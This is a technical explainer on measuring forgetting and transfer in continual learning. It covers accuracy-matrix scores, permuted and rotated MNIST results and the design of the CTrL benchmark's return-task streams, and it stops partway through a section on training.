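# Measuring forward and backward transfer in continual learning: does a model recover its first task after unrelated tasks and changed inputs?

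## What is measured when a model learns tasks in sequence

Continual learning means training one model on a sequence of tasks, called a stream, usually with little or no access to the data of earlier tasks. Almost all research on it uses neural networks, which compute their answers with many adjustable numbers called weights. Training on a task moves the weights towards values that give few errors on that task, but nothing in ordinary training keeps them near the values that an earlier task needed. Accuracy on the earlier task can therefore collapse after brief training on the next. This collapse is usually called catastrophic forgetting.

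*Continual Learning and Catastrophic Forgetting* (van de Ven, Soures and Kudithipudi, 2024) describes how the size of the effect surprised researchers. In 1986, Hinton and colleagues had supposed that the many small weight changes a new task requires would mostly cancel out in their effect on old tasks. But McCloskey and Cohen (1989) and Ratcliff (1990) found drastic losses in simple networks after very little new training. McCloskey and Cohen called the forgetting "catastrophic" because people forget far less in the same situation. The same network can learn both tasks when training mixes their examples, so the losses are not due to a lack of room in the network. When tasks arrive in sequence, training cannot mix them this way because the earlier data may be gone, private or take too many resources to go through again.

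To test whether a model can still do its first task, experimenters can follow that task with unrelated ones, called distractor tasks, and then present the first task again at the end of the stream. This return task may be identical to the original, or it may include an input perturbation, which is a change to the inputs, such as a new background colour or a rotation, that doesn't alter the correct answers.

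### Retention, recovery and transfer

A model might score 90% on its first task, 10% after the distractor tasks (no better than guessing among ten answers), and 85% after training on fifty labelled examples from the first task. Its retention, meaning its accuracy on the old task with no further training, is at chance level. Its recovery, meaning how easily it regains the task, looks good. But if a fresh model also reaches 85% from the same fifty examples, transfer, the advantage over starting fresh, is zero. The model has regained its first task, but this is very little evidence that it remembered anything.

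Psychologists have long distinguished retention from recovery. In 1885, Ebbinghaus measured forgetting by relearning savings, or how much less effort it takes to learn something again than to learn it the first time. Ashley, Ghiassian and Sutton (2021), in *Does the Adam Optimizer Exacerbate Catastrophic Forgetting?*, measured both retention and relearning in the same small networks. They took four classes from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and split them into two tasks of two classes each. The network alternated between the tasks over four phases, switching each time its running accuracy had stayed at 90% for five consecutive steps. Retention was the network's accuracy on the first task after training on the second. The relearning measure compared the length of the first phase with that of the third, when the network returned to the first task.

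The experiment compared four optimizers, the rules that turn errors into weight changes. RMSProp retained far more than the other three, but stochastic gradient descent, the simplest of the four, relearned fastest. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing images in the same format, retention was below 0.001 for all four, so only relearning speed distinguished them. These were shallow networks on very easy tasks, and the ranking may not hold for larger networks. The disagreement between the measures is the more important result, and Ashley and colleagues recommend that studies of forgetting between tasks report both. *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic* (2026) relates the difference between retention and relearning to psychologists' distinction between stored and accessible information, and to language models that regain a lost ability when given a different prompt.

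### Whether the model knows which task it faces

Two experiments can use the same stream and still differ greatly in difficulty, depending on what the model learns about the task at test time. Van de Ven and Tolias (2019), in *Three scenarios for continual learning*, sorted the possibilities. Take Split-MNIST, which divides the ten digits into five tasks of two digits each:

- In task-incremental learning the model receives the identity of the task, so it only has to choose between, say, 0 and 1.
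- In domain-incremental learning it does not, but every task has the same set of answers, for example "even" and "odd".
- In class-incremental learning it must choose among all ten digits, which means working out the task as well as the answer.

Telling a model which task an input belongs to can give away much of the answer. Chaudhry, Dokania and colleagues (2018), in *Riemannian Walk for Incremental Learning*, point to the extreme case of a task with a single label, where naming the task gives the answer. Task identity also changes which methods appear to work. Some methods protect old tasks by restricting how far the weights may move, and they do well when the model is told the task. Smith, Kuhlmann and colleagues (2026), in *In Two Minds about Lifelong Learning*, tested one of them, elastic weight consolidation, on Split-MNIST without task identity. Its final accuracy was 19.9%, against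 19.7% for a network with no protection and 98.1% for a network trained on all the digits together. A network that could recognize only the last two digits it learned would score about 20%.

When a model is given the task's identity, forgetting is easy to prevent. As van de Ven and colleagues observe, one can train a separate network for each task and use the right one, so a forgetting score of zero is a minor achievement in that setting. The harder goal is to do better than separate networks, by letting one task help another or by using less memory. *Efficient Continual Learning with Modular Networks and Task-Driven Priors* (Veniat, Denoyer and Ranzato, 2020) introduced CTrL, the benchmark closest to the question of the returning first task. The point matters for CTrL because its models receive a task number in both training and testing. However, the numbers only count positions in the stream,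 so a first task that returns in sixth place is labelled task 6, and the label doesn't show that the model has already trained on it.

### Baselines, and a way of looking inside

Most experiments use several simple methods as baselines. Plain fine-tuning trains one network on each task in turn, starting from the previous task's weights, and does nothing to protect earlier learning. Independent models use a new network for each task, which rules out both forgetting and transfer. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), introduced by Kirkpatrick and colleagues in 2017, adds to the training objective a penalty proportional to the sum of F(k) × (w(k) − w*(k))², where w(k) is a weight, w*(k) is its value after the earlier task, and F(k) is an estimate of how much that task depends on it. Experience replay stores a small number of old examples and mixes them into later training. Veniat and colleagues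 kept 15 per class.

The linear probe is a diagnostic that tests whether a network still carries information about an old task. The experimenter freezes the network, discards its output layer and trains a new linear one on labelled data from the old task. If the new layer does well, the network still carries the information, even if its own outputs for the task have become inaccurate. Davari, Asadi and colleagues (2022), in *Probing Representation Forgetting in Supervised and Unsupervised Continual Learning*, explain why probe accuracy and ordinary accuracy can differ. Suppose each task has its own output layer on top of shared features. If the order of the features is shuffled, every old output layer reads the wrong ones, and accuracy collapses although no information has been lost. In their experiments, a network learned ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, and then indoor scenes,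 birds and flowers. Under plain fine-tuning, its ordinary accuracy on ImageNet fell heavily, but its probe accuracy fell much less.

Recent work finds the same gap. In *Catastrophic Forgetting as Accessibility Collapse* (2026), accuracy on the first task fell from 0.548 to 0.000, yet linear layers trained on the frozen network could still recover much of the task, and the early parts of the network separated its classes better than when the network first learned it. In *Lost or Hidden?*, Filus, Corizzo and colleagues (2026) split a network's internal activity into thousands of narrow features, recorded which were active for a task just after training on it, and checked again after later tasks. Many seemed to have vanished, but a single linear mapping from the new activity to the old recovered a large share of them. The share they could decode shrank as tasks accumulated, so some of the information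 was probably lost.

On easy data, however, a good probe result is weak evidence of memory. Smith and colleagues trained probes on untrained networks and reached 97.2% accuracy on Split-MNIST, but 18.5% on Split-CIFAR-100, a harder set of colour photographs. A probe result therefore needs an untrained network as a baseline. Probes also usually train on all of the old task's data, so they can show that information is present, but not that a few examples would be enough to recover the task.

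### The accuracy matrix and the scores

Most of the scores in this field come from one table. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato (2017), in *Gradient Episodic Memory for Continual Learning*, test the model on every task in the stream each time it finishes learning one. The results fill the accuracy matrix R, whose entry R(i, j) is test accuracy on task j after training on task i. Each column follows a single task through time. The diagonal holds accuracies on tasks the model has just learned, the bottom row holds the final accuracies, and the entries above the diagonal belong to tasks the model has yet to train on. (Some papers swap the two indices.)

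Let T be the number of tasks, b(j) the accuracy of an untrained network on task j, and s(T) the accuracy of a fresh model trained only on the last task.

| Score | Formula | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Average accuracy | mean of R(T, j) over j = 1, …, T | higher is better |
| Backward transfer | mean of R(T, j) − R(j, j) over j = 1, …, T − 1 | negative means loss |
| Forgetting from the best | mean of [largest R(i, j) with i < T] − R(T, j) over j = 1, …, T − 1 | positive means loss |
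| Zero-shot forward transfer | mean of R(j − 1, j) − b(j) over j = 2, …, T | positive means earlier tasks help before any training on the new one |
| Accuracy drop | R(T, T) − R(1, 1), where task T is the return task | negative means the return falls short of the original |
| Transfer score | R(T, T) − s(T) | positive means the history helped |

Lopez-Paz and Ranzato defined average accuracy, backward transfer and zero-shot forward transfer. Chaudhry and colleagues defined forgetting as the drop from a task's best earlier accuracy. Veniat and colleagues defined the transfer score, and they also report the accuracy drop for their streams that return to an earlier task.

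Papers agree more on the formulas than on their names. In CTrL, Veniat and colleagues use "forgetting" to mean backward transfer, with the same sign. A CTrL forgetting score of −0.3 therefore means a loss of 30 percentage points, whereas −0.3 in Chaudhry and colleagues' measure would mean a gain. "Forward transfer" also has several meanings. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (2026) uses it for accuracy just after training minus a single-task baseline, which is close to the transfer score. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* (2026) gives two versions, and other work measures speed of learning.

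### A worked example

Suppose a model learns three tasks and produces this matrix:

| | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| After task 1 | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.10 |
| After task 2 | 0.94 | 0.85 | 0.15 |
| After task 3 | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.88 |

An untrained network scores 0.10 on each task, and a fresh model trained only on task 3 reaches 0.80.

Average accuracy is the mean of the bottom row, (0.80 + 0.75 + 0.88) / 3 = 0.81. Task 1 went from 0.90 to 0.80 and task 2 from 0.85 to 0.75, so backward transfer, the mean change, is −0.10. Forgetting from the best is measured from the highest earlier value in each column. Task 1 lost 0.14 from its high of 0.94 and task 2 lost 0.10 from its high of 0.85, so the mean loss is 0.12. Zero-shot forward transfer uses the entries just above the diagonal. The differences are 0.12 − 0.10 = 0.02 and 0.15 − 0.10 = 0.05, with a mean of 0.035. The transfer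 score is 0.88 − 0.80 = +0.08.

Task 3 is a new task here, so the accuracy drop is undefined. If it were task 1 again with a new background, the drop would be 0.88 − 0.90 = −0.02. The same final accuracy would then be slightly below the original performance and well above a fresh start. The accuracy drop and the transfer score differ only in what they subtract from R(T, T), so they must rank methods in the same order if all methods learn the first task equally well.

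Forgetting from the best was larger than the loss in backward transfer (0.12 against 0.10) because accuracy on task 1 rose while the model was learning task 2, and the model later lost that gain too. Chaudhry and colleagues proposed their measure with such cases in mind. In their example, accuracy on a task is 0.7, 0.8, 0.6 and then 0.5 as training proceeds, so the loss in backward transfer is 0.2 and forgetting from the best is 0.3.

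Forgetting from the best is always at least as large as minus backward transfer. The best accuracy on task j is at least R(j, j), the accuracy just after learning it, because R(j, j) is one of the values over which the maximum is taken. Subtracting the final accuracy R(T, j) from both and averaging over the earlier tasks preserves the inequality. The two measures are equal when every earlier task was at its best immediately after the model learned it. Smith and colleagues give this argument, and the two figures coincide in most of their results. One exception is learning without forgetting, a method that discourages changes in the network's outputs. On Split-CIFAR-100, its forgetting is 4.6 points and its backward transfer is −3.9.

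Definitions of forgetting differ in whether the best accuracy can come from the final row. The formula in the table excludes that row, so a task that ends at its highest accuracy gets a negative score, which indicates a gain. *Repurposing Adversarial Perturbations for Continual Learning* includes the final row, so its forgetting score cannot fall below zero and does not show late improvements.

### What a single score can hide

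Average accuracy is easy to misread because models that fail in different ways can get the same score. Van de Ven and colleagues compare two models that both average 50% across two tasks. One scores 0% on the first task and 100% on the second, so it has completely forgotten the first task. The other scores 100% on the first task and 0% on the second because it has learned nothing new.

A model that barely learns can score well on backward transfer because it has little to forget. Learning without Forgetting had the best backward transfer of any method that Smith and colleagues tested on Split-MNIST, at +0.1 points, but its final accuracy was 24.2%. Backward transfer is also an average over all earlier tasks, so it dilutes a change on the task of interest. In a sequence of six tasks, a fall of 0.50 on the first task and no change on the others gives a backward transfer of −0.10.

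Zero-shot forward transfer tends to stay near zero even if earlier tasks have taught the network useful features, because a network has no working outputs for classes it has never trained on.

A return task makes the matrix even harder to interpret, because training on it may improve performance on the original first task. If so, the bottom row mixes retention with recovery. The entry R(T − 1, 1), measured after the last distractor task and before the return task, isolates retention. The accuracy drop also depends on how much data the return task supplies. With few examples, even a set of independent models can show a large drop without having forgotten anything.

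## Permuted and rotated digits: changed inputs with no return to the first task

Two classic streams, permuted MNIST and rotated MNIST, alter the same set of digits in a new way for each task. Permuted MNIST applies the same fixed shuffle of the pixels to every image in a task. The shuffled digits look like noise to a person, but a fully connected network learns one shuffle about as easily as another because its architecture doesn't encode which pixels are neighbours. Rotated MNIST turns every image in a task by the same fixed angle. Both changes are input perturbations because the labels are the ten digits in every task. A small exception is that a 6 rotated by 180 degrees looks like a 9, so a model that isn't given the angle cannot always tell them apart.

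The permuted and rotated digit streams can be used to measure how much of the first task a model retains while the inputs keep changing. Because neither stream returns to that task, they can't be used to measure how much retraining the model would need to regain it.

### Twenty tasks and one pass

Most experiments before 2017 used few tasks, plenty of data and several passes over it. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato made the streams harder by using 20 tasks with 1,000 training examples each and training on each example only once. They used a small network with two hidden layers of 100 units. For rotated MNIST, they rotated the digits by angles between 0 and 180 degrees.

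They compared their own method, gradient episodic memory (GEM), with plain fine-tuning of a single network, EWC, independent models, and a network that has a separate input layer for each task. GEM stores some examples of every task, here 256 per task, or about a quarter of the training data. Before each update it computes the gradient g on the new examples, the direction in weight space that raises the error fastest, and a gradient g(k) on the stored examples of each earlier task k. A small step against g changes the error on task k by roughly minus the step size times the inner product of g and g(k). If the inner product is zero or more for every earlier task, the step should not raise the error on any of them, and GEM takes it. Otherwise GEM replaces g with the nearest vector that meets this condition for every earlier task.

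Suppose there are only two weights, with g = (1, 0) and g(k) = (−1, 1). The inner product is −1, so the step would increase the error on the old task. The nearest permitted vector is (0.5, 0.5), which still reduces the error on the new task and leaves the old error roughly unchanged. The constraint prevents old errors from rising but allows them to fall, so backward transfer can be positive.

On rotated MNIST, Lopez-Paz and Ranzato also varied the number of passes over each task's data. Each cell below gives average accuracy, then backward transfer.

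| Method | One pass | Two passes | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tasks mixed together | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 |
| GEM | 0.86 / +0.05 | 0.88 / +0.02 | 0.89 / −0.02 |
| Separate input layers | 0.76 / −0.02 | 0.72 / −0.11 | 0.59 / −0.28 |
| Independent models | 0.56 / 0.00 | 0.64 / 0.00 | 0.67 / 0.00 |
| EWC | 0.55 / −0.19 | 0.59 / −0.17 | 0.61 / −0.11 |
| Single network | 0.53 / −0.08 | 0.49 / −0.25 | 0.43 / −0.40 |

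GEM did as well as a network trained on all 20 tasks at once, which is the usual upper bound. Its backward transfer of +0.05 is doubtful, because the full accuracy matrix that Lopez-Paz and Ranzato print for GEM on this stream has the same average accuracy, 0.86, but a backward transfer of only +0.0048. GEM forgot almost nothing by either figure, but the evidence that training on later rotations improved accuracy on earlier ones is weak.

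The gain is clearer on permuted digits, where GEM's accuracy on the first task rose from 0.73 just after learning it to 0.80 after all 20 tasks. Even this gain may not come from the later tasks, because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato added a constant to the projection that favours lower errors on old tasks, which in effect trains the model somewhat further on the stored examples.

EWC, which stores no examples, lost much more. In *Continual Deep Learning by Functional Regularisation of Memorable Past*, Pan, Swaroop and colleagues (2020) suggest that methods of this kind can disappoint because a network's outputs depend on its weights in a complicated way. Keeping the weights near their old values therefore does not necessarily preserve the old predictions. GEM directly constrains errors on real examples.

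### Little forgetting, poor accuracy

The single network's backward transfer fell from −0.08 with one pass to −0.40 with five, and its average accuracy fell from 0.53 to 0.43. The mean accuracy just after learning each task equals average accuracy minus (T − 1)/T times backward transfer, because the last task has no time to change. This is 0.53 + 0.95 × 0.08, or about 0.61, with one pass, and 0.43 + 0.95 × 0.40, or 0.81, with five. The extra passes made the network much better at each new task, but the additional forgetting outweighed that gain.

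So the mild −0.08 partly reflects how little the network had learned. In the accuracy matrix for one pass, it scored only 0.28 on the first rotation just after training on it. The next three tasks raised this to 0.48, and the later ones lowered it to 0.21. The loss on this task is 0.06 as measured by backward transfer, but 0.26 when measured from the best accuracy.

Independent models cannot forget, so their backward transfer is zero in every column, but their average accuracy was only 0.56 to 0.67. Each had five hidden units per layer, a twentieth of the single network's, and only 1,000 examples to learn from. On permuted digits their average was even lower, at 0.45. The single network averaged 0.60 there despite a backward transfer of −0.20, so it would be the better choice for someone who needed all 20 tasks.

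These models are also not fully independent, because Lopez-Paz and Ranzato let each new network start as a copy of the previous one if that worked better, which it did on both streams. On permuted digits, accuracy just after training rose from 0.18 on the first task to 0.57 on the last. All shuffles are about equally hard, so the rise suggests that earlier training helped. A baseline for the transfer score has to start from scratch and should have the same size and data as the model under test, but the independent models in this experiment meet neither requirement.

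### Why permuted digits are a poor test of transfer

That climb happened in tiny networks with very little data. In more ordinary conditions, almost nothing can transfer between permuted-digit tasks, and fresh networks already score too high for any transfer to be measured. Each new shuffle scatters the pixels of every stroke, so the features a network learned for one task are useless for the next. Only the later layers, which turn features into digit names, could carry over. With enough data, a fresh network learns any shuffle almost perfectly. When Veniat and colleagues ran permuted MNIST, independent models and the best continual learning methods all reached 0.98. At that level, a method that transfers well and one that cannot transfer at all will both have a transfer score of about zero.

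Adding tasks doesn't solve the problem. Veniat and colleagues mention a stream of 2,500 tasks, all permutations of MNIST, which they say may give little insight into transfer. Their benchmark, CTrL, controls how closely the tasks are related and how much data each has.

Permuted digits remain a reasonable test of retention because they cause plenty of forgetting for a method to prevent. On this stream, the single network's accuracy on its first task fell from 0.78 to 0.45 over the next 18 tasks.

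### Accuracy before any training on the new task

Zero-shot forward transfer, a model's gain over an untrained network before it trains on the new task, was much higher on rotated digits than on permuted digits. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato found less than 0.01 for every method on permuted digits. On rotated digits, they found 0.43 for the single network, 0.55 for EWC and 0.66 for GEM.

After training on the first rotation alone, GEM's accuracy was 0.72 on that task, 0.64 on the second, 0.53 on the third and 0.11 on the tenth. Accuracy falls steadily along the stream, as it would if the angles came in increasing order. If they did, each new task was nearly identical to the one the network had just learned, and the high forward transfer score of 0.66 largely measures that similarity. The network with separate input layers scored only 0.02 for forward transfer on the same stream because the input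 layer for the next task was still untrained.

Permuted digits give near-zero scores because the network cannot classify the new inputs, even though its outputs for the ten digits are already trained. When a task brings new classes, the network has no trained outputs for them. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's third stream divided 100 classes of photographs into 20 tasks of five classes each. The single network's zero-shot forward transfer was −0.0006, but its accuracy on each task just after training on it rose from 0.31 for the first task to 0.73 for the last. Some of that rise may come from differences in difficulty between the tasks, but a zero-shot score near zero still does not reliably show whether earlier tasks helped.

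*FreeMOCA* (Asadi, Han and colleagues, 2026) reports the same pattern in malware detection. Forward transfer differed far more between its two settings than between methods. In one setting, each task introduced new families of malware, and forward transfer was at most 0.0002 for all ten methods, even though their average accuracies on Windows malware ranged from about 9% to 66%. In the other setting, the two classes stayed the same and only the month or year of the data changed. Forward transfer there was between 0.88 and 0.92 for every method.

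Smith and colleagues replace the missing outputs with a linear probe. After the network finishes task j − 1, they fit the probe on task j and subtract the accuracy of the same kind of probe on an untrained network from its accuracy. The average of these differences from the second task onwards measures how useful the network's features are for the next task.

The results depended more on the data than on the method. On Split-Fashion-MNIST, which has five tasks of two clothing classes each, every method gained between 11.1 and 12.8 points over an untrained network. Plain fine-tuning gained 11.1, although its final accuracy was only 20%. On Split-MNIST, the differences from an untrained network ranged from −5.7 to +1.5 points, because probes on untrained networks already did so well that there was little room to improve.

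The gains on Split-CIFAR-100 were much larger, from 34 to 52 points, but they are harder to interpret. The two methods with the highest gains had about 140 million weights, against 11 million for the rest. The baseline methods also used early layers already trained on CIFAR-10, a related set of photographs. If the untrained network in the comparison lacked those layers, part of the gain comes from this earlier training rather than the stream. A probe's baseline should match the model in everything except the tasks the model has learned.

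### Three scores called forward transfer

Papers use "forward transfer" for at least three different calculations. The last column of this table shows each calculation for the three-task example in the previous section.

| What it measures | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot gain over an untrained model | mean of R(j − 1, j) − b(j) over j = 2, …, T | 0.035 |
| Gain over an independent model after training | R(j, j) − s(j), for the last task or averaged over tasks | 0.08 |
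| Zero-shot accuracy with no baseline | mean of R(i, j) over all i < j | 0.123 |

When the transfer score covers only the last task, it is the gain after training. Asadi and colleagues use zero-shot accuracy with no baseline, so their values can be as high as 0.92.

Leaving out the baseline makes the score hard to interpret. With two equally common classes, random guessing scores about 0.5, so 0.92 is a gain of roughly 0.42. With ten classes, guessing scores 0.1. Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's independent models have a zero-shot gain of exactly zero on rotated digits because the network for a future task has not started training. Without a baseline, they would score about 0.11. The version without a baseline also averages over every future task, while the zero-shot gain uses only the next one. Apart from any difference in baseline, a stream whose tasks change gradually will therefore look better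 on the zero-shot gain.

Zero-shot gain and gain after training can also differ for the same model. On rotated digits with ample data, a network might start each new task at 0.75 accuracy and finish at 0.98, while a fresh network starts at 0.10 and also finishes at 0.98. The zero-shot gain would be 0.65 and the gain after training would be zero. The reverse happens when a task has new classes, because a model with useful features starts at chance but then learns far better than a fresh one. When a first task returns after unrelated tasks, the gain after training is the more useful measure if the model gets new labelled examples. If it gets none, only its accuracy before training matters, which measures retention.

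### The same stream with different boundaries

All of these scores also depend on where one task ends and the next begins. This is easy to check with the single network on rotated digits, because its training rule ignores the boundaries. Under Lopez-Paz and Ranzato's division, its accuracy on the first rotation fell from 0.28 just after training to 0.21 at the end, and on the second from 0.45 to 0.27, a mean change of −0.12. If the first two rotations count as one task, the starting point for both becomes the accuracy after the second rotation, when the network scored 0.42 on the first and 0.45 on the second. The mean change is then −0.19. Measured forgetting on these digits grows by more than half, even though the network, the examples and the final accuracy are the same.

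Korte, Bedhotiya and colleagues (2026) tested this dependence in *Implicit Assumptions About Tasks in Continual Learning*. They trained a student network to reproduce the outputs of a teacher network whose weights moved along a smooth path, which they divided into 5, 10 or 50 tasks. The student always received 10,000 training examples and made the same number of updates in total, so each task had 2,000, 1,000 or 200 examples. After the last task, they tested the student on every task.

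Dividing the path into more tasks changed which parts the student retained. Its error was higher on the parts least like the final task and lower on parts that resembled it, even if those had come much earlier. Korte and colleagues also reordered the tasks in the 50-task version. Reversing the stream reversed the pattern of errors along the path. When they shuffled the tasks, a task's place on the path no longer had any relation to how well the student retained it. When they made the teacher travel further, so that the tasks were less alike, the final error rose on all of them.

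The order should matter for rotated digits too. If the angles came in random order instead of in sequence, the network would often go from one angle to a very different one, and GEM's zero-shot forward transfer of 0.66 would probably fall.

Two features of the design limit what the experiments can show about forgetting. Korte and colleagues measure forgetting as the final error on each task and don't compare it with the error just after learning, so a task the student never learned well looks the same as one it lost. Dividing the path into more tasks also changes the data, because the student trains on the teacher at five points along the path when there are five tasks and at fifty points when there are fifty. The results therefore combine the effect of moving the boundaries with the effect of sampling the path more finely.

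Korte and colleagues predict that if the training rule ignores task boundaries, moving them will change the forgetting and transfer scores but not the error on each example. The merged rotations above behave this way. But many methods do use the boundaries. EWC estimates which weights matter at the end of each task, and replay methods may use the boundary to decide which examples to keep. For these methods, moving the boundaries changes the training as well as the scores. Two papers that report results on permuted MNIST may also have used different streams, because the experimenter draws the shuffles at random.

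## The CTrL stream: first task, four unrelated tasks, first task with new background colours

CTrL (Continual Transfer Learning) is a set of six streams, four of which end by returning to their first task. In one of the four, the first task is to recognize handwritten digits, and the last task repeats it with a different background colour.

Veniat and colleagues built CTrL because the streams then in use could show forgetting but revealed little about transfer. Nobody had controlled how closely the tasks in a stream were related, so a transfer score near zero could mean either that a model had failed to use its earlier learning or that the earlier tasks contained nothing useful. For example, their own method can reuse parts of earlier networks, but on permuted digits and Split-CIFAR-100 it became a set of independent models because each task was distinct and had plenty of data.

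Korte and colleagues reviewed a selection of continual learning benchmarks in 2026, not including CTrL, and found that most specify how the experimenter made the tasks but not how similar the tasks are. One exception is Continual World, a set of robot tasks with a measured transfer score for every pair, but those scores depend on the learner used to measure them.

CTrL controls how related the tasks are by choosing their datasets. The last task comes from the same dataset as the first, usually with one deliberate change, and the tasks in between come from other datasets. The main measure is the transfer score. Facebook AI's *CTrL and MNTDP* (2021), which announced the benchmark, presents the comparison with a fresh model as the central idea. The fresh model has the same architecture and data, unlike the undersized independent models in the rotated-digit experiments.

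### The stream with changed backgrounds, task by task

The colour stream has six tasks. The validation images are labelled examples held out from training and used to choose the model's training settings.

| Position | Images | Training | Validation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Handwritten digits on a coloured background | 4,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | CIFAR-10: photographs of animals and vehicles | 400 | 200 |
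| 3 | Photographs of textures | 400 | 200 |
| 4 | Fashion-MNIST: clothing | 400 | 200 |
| 5 | SVHN: photographs of house numbers | 400 | 200 |
| 6 | The digits again, with a different background colour | 50 | 30 |

Veniat and colleagues' coloured digits are a simpler form of Rainbow-MNIST in which only the background colour varies. *Online Meta-Learning* (2019) introduced Rainbow-MNIST with seven background colours, two sizes and four rotations, which makes 56 combinations.

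The paper contains two slips that affect how to read this stream. According to a caption, the return task has "an order of magnitude less data" than the first, but the drop from 4,000 images to 50 is 80-fold. The paper is also inconsistent about the number of classes. In the main text, tasks have five classes each in the five shorter streams and ten each in the 100-task stream, while the appendix reverses these numbers.

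The appendix is almost certainly right. The texture task uses 400 training images, and the texture dataset has only about 40 per class (1,880 images in 47 classes), so the task needs ten classes rather than five. Guessing therefore scores about 10% on the return task, and the model gets about five training images per digit.

The model trains on those 50 images before the test, so the stream measures how well it relearns the first task from a handful of examples (few-shot recovery), not whether the original digit classifier still works when the colours change. To test the original classifier, an experimenter would have to run it on the recoloured digits without further training, once straight after the first task and once after the four distractors. The first result would show how sensitive the classifier was to colour from the start, and the drop between the two would show the effect of the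 distractors.

A model may score poorly on this stream even if it keeps a digit classifier that works perfectly on the new background colours, because it starts task 6 with a new output layer and fails to reuse the old features.

### How much of the colour change reaches the network

Before training, Veniat and colleagues normalize the images' red, green and blue values separately, subtracting each colour's mean in the task's own training set and dividing by its standard deviation. This may remove part of the perturbation.

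Suppose all the images in a task have the same background, with a green value of 0.2, and white strokes, with a green value of 1.0, cover a fifth of the pixels. The mean green value is then 0.36 and the standard deviation 0.32. After normalization, the background becomes (0.20 − 0.36) / 0.32 = −0.5 and the strokes become (1.00 − 0.36) / 0.32 = 2. If the background's green value rises to 0.6, the mean becomes 0.68 and the standard deviation 0.16, so the normalized values are again −0.5 and 2. The network therefore receives the same green values as before.

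Normalization cannot remove a change in which colour channels distinguish the digit from its background. White strokes on a pure red background are invisible in the red channel, because white is also fully red, so the network has to detect them from green and blue. On a pure green background it has to use red and blue, so a first layer that had come to rely on green would need to change. The difficulty of the return task therefore depends on which colours are used, and Veniat and colleagues do not name them. Normalization would also remove less of the difference if a task mixed several background colours.

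### The companion streams

The other four short streams all end with CIFAR-10. Apart from the first and last tasks, every task in them has 400 training images.

| Stream | First task | Tasks in between | Last task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less data (S⁻) | CIFAR-10, 4,000 images | digits, textures, clothing, house numbers | CIFAR-10, 400 images |
| More data (S⁺) | CIFAR-10, 400 images | the same four | CIFAR-10, 4,000 images |
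| Shuffled labels (Sout) | CIFAR-10, 4,000 images | the same four | CIFAR-10, 400 images, labels reassigned |
| No related task (Spl) | digits, 400 images | textures, clothing, house numbers | CIFAR-10, 4,000 images |

In the less-data stream, the task stays the same, so a model that still has its first classifier and can detect that it applies could reuse it unchanged. A poor result means the model either lost the old solution or failed to find it.

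The more-data stream reverses the sizes. A fresh model can learn well from 4,000 images, so earlier learning has little to add, and the danger is that a model holds on to a poorer solution that it learned from 400. Veniat and colleagues call this knowledge update. (A caption in their paper puts the return in fifth place after three distractors, but their data table has it sixth, after four.)

Shuffling the labels changes the class numbers assigned to the images, but not the images themselves. If "horse" was class 3 in the first task, it might be class 5 in the last. The features that distinguish horses from ships are as useful as before, but the old output layer now gives the wrong number for every class that moved. The colour stream does the opposite, changing the images and keeping the labels. The paper uses the same symbol for both altered tasks, so their definitions look identical, but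 Veniat and colleagues use separate symbols in their conference slides.

The stream with no related task tests whether a model can still learn a new task after four others. The earlier tasks offer little useful to transfer, so a transfer score of about zero is the best one can reasonably expect. A clearly negative score means that the earlier tasks interfered with learning the new one, or that the model had too little capacity left.

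Two comparisons between these streams are well controlled. The less-data and shuffled-label streams use the same amounts of the same datasets in the same order, so a difference in results comes from the new labels, apart from chance differences in the images drawn and in training. The stream with no related task is the more-data stream without its first task, so comparing those two shows the effect of seeing 400 CIFAR-10 images at the start.

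CTrL's sixth stream has 100 tasks of five classes each and mainly tests whether models can cope with a long sequence. Each task has either 25 training images or up to 5,000. The, smaller set is used for half of the first 33 tasks, three quarters of the next 33 and all of the rest, so a model has to rely more and more on earlier learning. Some tasks return by accident. In the example that Veniat and colleagues print, task 72 uses the digits 7, 1, 2, 0 and 6, and task 81 uses the same five in another order.

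### The missing control conditions

The colour stream has no matched control of this kind. The less-data stream brings back its first task without any perturbation, but it also uses photographs instead of digits, provides 400 images when the task returns instead of 50, and has different distractors. If a model recovers well there and badly in the colour stream, any of these differences could be the reason.

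Four further conditions would be needed to explain a result on the colour stream:

- the same digits in their original colour, with 50 images, after the same four distractors. This would show the cost of the colour change.
- the recoloured digits, with 50 images, straight after the first task. This would show the cost of the distractors.
- the digits in their original colour, with 50 images, straight after the first task. With this condition one could see whether the distractors do more damage when the colour changes too.
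- the colour stream without its first task. This would show whether any benefit really comes from the earlier digits.

Suppose a model returning to its first task scored 95% with neither distractors nor a colour change, 90% with distractors only, 85% with a colour change only, and 65% with both. The distractors would lower its score by 5 points when the colour stayed the same and by 20 points when it changed. One would conclude that the model had kept its first task fairly well but had lost much of its ability to adapt it to a new colour. CTrL measures only the score with both, so it can't distinguish this model from one that was unharmed by the distractors and would have scored 65% on the recoloured digits without them.

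Removing the first task matters more here than in the other streams because one of the distractors, house numbers, is somewhat related to it. House numbers are digits, often on coloured backgrounds, and they come immediately before the digits return. Veniat and colleagues treat tasks from different datasets as unrelated, which is more reasonable for clothing and textures. A model could learn something useful from the house numbers even if it had forgotten the first task completely. The gain may be small with only 400 house-number photographs, but the transfer score would count it as part of the benefit of the model's earlier training.

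CTrL's transfer score controls for the small number of images, because the fresh model trains on the same 50. The accuracy drop has no such control, so it combines the effects of an 80-fold cut in data, new background colours and four intervening tasks.

All four return streams also have exactly four distractors, so they cannot show how recovery changes as the gap gets longer. Korte and colleagues found that none of the benchmarks they reviewed varies either how abruptly the data change or the schedule of training on each task while holding the other fixed, so an experimenter cannot attribute a result to either factor alone. *A Probabilistic Framework for Modular Continual Learning* (2023) adapted CTrL's sequences to other kinds of task in a benchmark called BELL.

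### Training and tuning

Most of the methods that Veniat and colleagues compare use the same small convolutional network, with about 600,000 weights. The shuffled-label stream needs the task number that CTrL gives every method, because the same picture of a horse may have different correct labels in the first and last tasks, and the picture doesn't show which label applies. In the colour stream, the digits keep their labels, so a model that mistook a recoloured 3 for a first-task image could still answer correctly.

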